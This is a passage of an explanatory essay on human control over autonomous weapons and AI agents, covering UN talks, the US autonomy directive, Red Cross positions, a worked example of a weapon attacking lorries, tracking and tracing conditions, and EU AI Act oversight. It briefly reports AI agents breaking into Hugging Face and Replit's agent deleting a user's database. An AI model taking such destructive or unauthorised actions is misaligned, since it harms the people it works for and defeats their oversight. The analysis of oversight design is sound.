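The 2011 Brimstone attack near Sebha seems to have targeted a specific group of vehicles, since NATO had located them before the Tornados fired. But the chair also said that a system's capability is what matters. Brimstone can search an area for vehicles that nobody has picked out, so it would probably still count as an autonomous weapon.

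The group adopted its report by consensus that evening. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the following week, includes in den Bosch's description of a requirement for control and human judgment, with measures for exercising them. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

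On 21 November the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 but didn't commit to binding rules, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". The members still decide by consensus, so one country can insist that any agreement be voluntary. The law of war applies to these weapons, but for now the group's list of limits isn't binding.

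### The American stop-or-ask rule

The United States already has its own policy, Directive 3000.09. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required a weapon to complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with what commanders and operators intended. If it couldn't, it had to stop or seek more input from an operator before continuing.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) adds geographic area and other relevant constraints to the 2012 wording, and replaces "seek" with "obtain" in the requirement for operator input. A weapon that asked for input and received no answer could arguably have carried on under the 2012 wording, but now has to stop.

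Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the directive's 2012 version, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum duration or area, because the limits depend on what commanders and operators intend. A commander could have a weapon search a whole province for nine hours without breaking this rule.

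This rule also only requires the weapon to stop attacking, not to end its flight. Deveraux thinks the directive requires the weapon to self-destruct or return to base, and either would be a sensible way to comply, but this rule doesn't require them.

The rule also depends on the weapon detecting that it has reached a limit. Suppose a munition is restricted to a square of 20 square kilometres, about 4.5 kilometres on each side, and jamming has shifted its position estimate one kilometre too far west. A one-kilometre strip just beyond the eastern edge would then appear to be inside the boundary. The strip covers about 4.5 square kilometres, equal to 22 per cent of the permitted area, and the munition could attack a vehicle there without stopping or requesting operator input.

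The US directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and three to approve them again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks are exempt if they target only objects. According to Scharre, the 2023 version also exempts networked systems that provide this defense with nobody nearby to shut them down by hand.

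The directive doesn't cover mines or autonomous cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to a military version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include both the drone or missile and the software that selects targets and decides when to strike.

The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which an operator could exercise by choosing the area and target class before launch. Under the 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its targets after activation "without further intervention by a human operator". A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which is misleading if it means that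 a person approves each attack.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), aims to speed up the military's use of AI by removing "unnecessary barriers". It also calls for reliable, controllable systems, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed.

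Under a strict reading, this definition would exclude a weapon operating where communications are blocked, since nobody can monitor or correct it during flight. The Pentagon could also read the definition more loosely, as the ability to make corrections between missions.

A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. An enemy could also manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to restrict American forces. The weapon's limits would then have to withstand attempts to make it hit the wrong target as well as attempts to protect the intended one.

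The memorandum also requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier therefore couldn't keep for itself the kind of stop switch that OpenAI has for its research models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had already taken coercive action against Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

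The 90 days ended on 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a revised directive. Some of the new policy may stay secret, because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach an initial level of readiness by 1 October 2027.

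### Can people exercise control in advance?

Turkey told the UN group that the text allows autonomous functions within mission parameters a human has already authorised. According to the UN transcript, it added that "control and human judgment" doesn't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey was describing what the text permits, which doesn't commit it to the view that preset parameters are always enough.

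Israel's argument for judgement through design and planning is closer to that view. So is Michael Carey's argument, in the Lieber Institute essay, that preset limits still work when signals are jammed.

The Red Cross partly agrees. It told the UN group that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Limits on time and area help people do that, but the Red Cross also wants the two additions in its working paper and a way to deactivate the weapon.

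*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), written for SIPRI and the Red Cross, supports a similar combination of limits on the weapon, control over its surroundings and human supervision.

Bode and Watts go further in their 2023 study of loitering munitions, recommending that states preserve direct human assessment of specific targets in real time, in addition to limits on area and duration.

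The position of Stop Killer Robots is less clear. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and the peace organisation WILPF quotes the campaign's call for strong rules to protect human judgement. Neither point requires a person to assess every attack as it happens, so the campaign's position seems closer to the Red Cross's than to Bode and Watts's.

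The main disagreement is over whether someone must still be able to act after launch. One proposal at the last UN session would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this seemed to imply constant human control, which isn't feasible when an air defence system has seconds to respond. Bangladesh had the opposite worry, that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural".

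### A civilian lorry inside the area

Suppose a weapon is allowed to attack any lorry in a 20-square-kilometre area, because the enemy uses lorries to carry ammunition. The area contains ten enemy lorries and five civilian ones, which look the same to the weapon's sensors. The weapon recognises every lorry correctly, but a third of the vehicles it is allowed to attack are civilian.

If control in advance is enough, it depends on what the commander could reasonably have expected at launch. A commander who had good evidence that the area contained no civilian lorries may have exercised proper control even if the weapon then hit one. Singapore similarly said that the law judges a weapon's anticipated effects and doesn't require perfect prediction. But a commander who knew about the five civilian lorries made the target class too broad, and the attack was probably unlawful.

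The ICRC would change the target class because a tank is a military objective by nature, while an ordinary lorry is one only because of how someone uses it, and that use can change during the weapon's flight. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike.

Under Bode and Watts's proposal, a person would review each lorry before the weapon attacked it. The table compares these options using invented error rates. In this example, the weapon mistakes one lorry in 20 for an armoured vehicle, there are enough munitions to attack everything the rule allows, and the reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the civilian lorries and 10 per cent of the enemy ones.

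| Rule | Enemy lorries attacked (of 10) | Civilian lorries attacked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Any lorry, no review | 10 | 5 |
| Any lorry, a person reviews each attack | 9 | 1 |
| Any lorry, review required but the link is jammed | 0 | 0 |
| Armoured vehicles only, no review | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In this example, narrowing the class protects civilians better than the reviewer does, and it still works under jamming. But it spares almost all the ammunition lorries, so a military that badly needs to destroy them will prefer the reviewer, or will be tempted to use the broad class without a reviewer.

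The reviewer's 80 per cent also depends on a clear picture and enough time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and little information beyond the system's own label.

The example also shows why a limit on the number of engagements isn't redundant when area and flight time are already limited. If the weapon chooses lorries at random and can attack only one, it has a 33 per cent chance of hitting a civilian lorry. Within the same area and flight time, the chance of hitting at least one rises to 74 per cent with three attacks and 96 per cent with six.

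Civilians can also arrive after launch. If civilian lorries enter the area at random, at an average of one an hour, the chance that at least one arrives is 86 per cent during a two-hour flight and 22 per cent during a 15-minute flight. A commander who can't intervene after launch therefore has a strong reason to keep the flight short.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for control. Neither requires a person to approve each action:

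- Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing means that its actions trace back to at least one person, among its designers or users, who understands what it can do and understands their own moral responsibility for its effects.

In the lorry example, one relevant reason is that soldiers shouldn't attack civilians, and the relevant fact is whether the lorry is civilian. The weapon attacks either way, so it fails the tracking condition.

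A weapon over an empty desert is a less clear case. It may never hit a civilian, but only because none are there, and it would attack a civilian lorry if one appeared. One reply is to apply the condition to the weapon and its operators together. The commander chose the desert because it was empty, so the combined system responded to the right reason, at least at launch. Once jamming cuts the link to the operators, the system can respond to new facts only if the weapon can detect them itself.

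Tracing is easier to satisfy in advance. A commander who knows how often the weapon mistakes lorries for armoured vehicles, and accepts responsibility for sending it, could meet the condition without watching the strike. The Patriot crew had a chance to prevent the shot at the Tornado, but the Army had never taught them that the software could misclassify aircraft. If nobody else in the chain understood this and accepted responsibility for it, the shootdown fails the tracing condition even though people were present.

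### A signed budget

The conditions also apply to a shopping agent whose user has signed a $60 limit per purchase. A wallet that blocks anything above $60 responds reliably to one of the user's reasons, the wish not to lose more than that on one item. It doesn't respond to the user's wish for a reasonable price, so it would allow the overpriced $58 ink cartridge.

A signature proves that the user approved the limit, but not that they understood it. Some users won't realise that a limit per purchase doesn't cap the total. The engineer who built the wallet may understand this but feel no responsibility for how someone else's agent spends money. Tracing then fails, because the person who understands the limit isn't the one who is responsible.

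The approval screen could help by showing the worst case, such as "this agent can spend up to $300 before midnight". The wallet would also have to enforce that total, which FARIGATE, for example, doesn't yet do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and most assessments of people's creditworthiness. A shopping agent normally isn't high-risk, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

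The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Suppose an employer lets an agent reject up to 200 applications a week that don't meet written criteria. These limits wouldn't satisfy Article 14 by themselves, because people must also be able to monitor and interrupt the agent. But the article doesn't generally require a person to approve every rejection. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, and usually requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

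Article 14 is therefore closer to the Red Cross's position than to Bode and Watts's. It covers much of the tracing condition because it requires somebody to understand the system. It helps with tracking only if that person notices when the agent ignores a good reason, such as an applicant's equivalent foreign qualification. The requirement to be aware of excessive trust may not help much, because programmers often approve actions without reading them.

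According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed companies' duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

### Actions that people can undo

If an AI agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the employer can reopen the application until someone else gets the job. Suppose ten of the 200 rejections in a week are wrong, and a manager checks 20 at random. The manager has about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, and can then review the remaining rejections and correct any that are wrong. This is real control, even though nobody approved the rejections beforehand.

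Reversible mistakes also do less harm. If two of an agent's 100 purchases are $60 mistakes and its owner can recover 90 per cent of that money, the expected loss is $12. A preset cap and a weekly check may be enough. The time its owner would spend approving all 100 purchases would probably be worth more than the money saved.

Many software actions aren't reversible, however. Lemkin recovered the database that Replit's agent had deleted, but Salesloft's customers couldn't undo the theft of their support-case data in the Drift breach. Publishing private data, sending an email and attacking someone else's computer can also cause lasting harm. Before taking such an action, an agent that can reach its owner should stop and ask, even if its limits allow the action.

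A delay can make an irreversible action safer. A company could hold its agent's emails for ten minutes, or its payments for a day, so that somebody can cancel them. A loitering munition could circle before it attacks, but this helps only if an operator can still reach it, and the target may drive away in the meantime. If communications are cut off, nobody can cancel the attack, so the limits on target class, area, flight time and number of attacks have to be much tighter than they would be for an agent whose mistakes people can correct.
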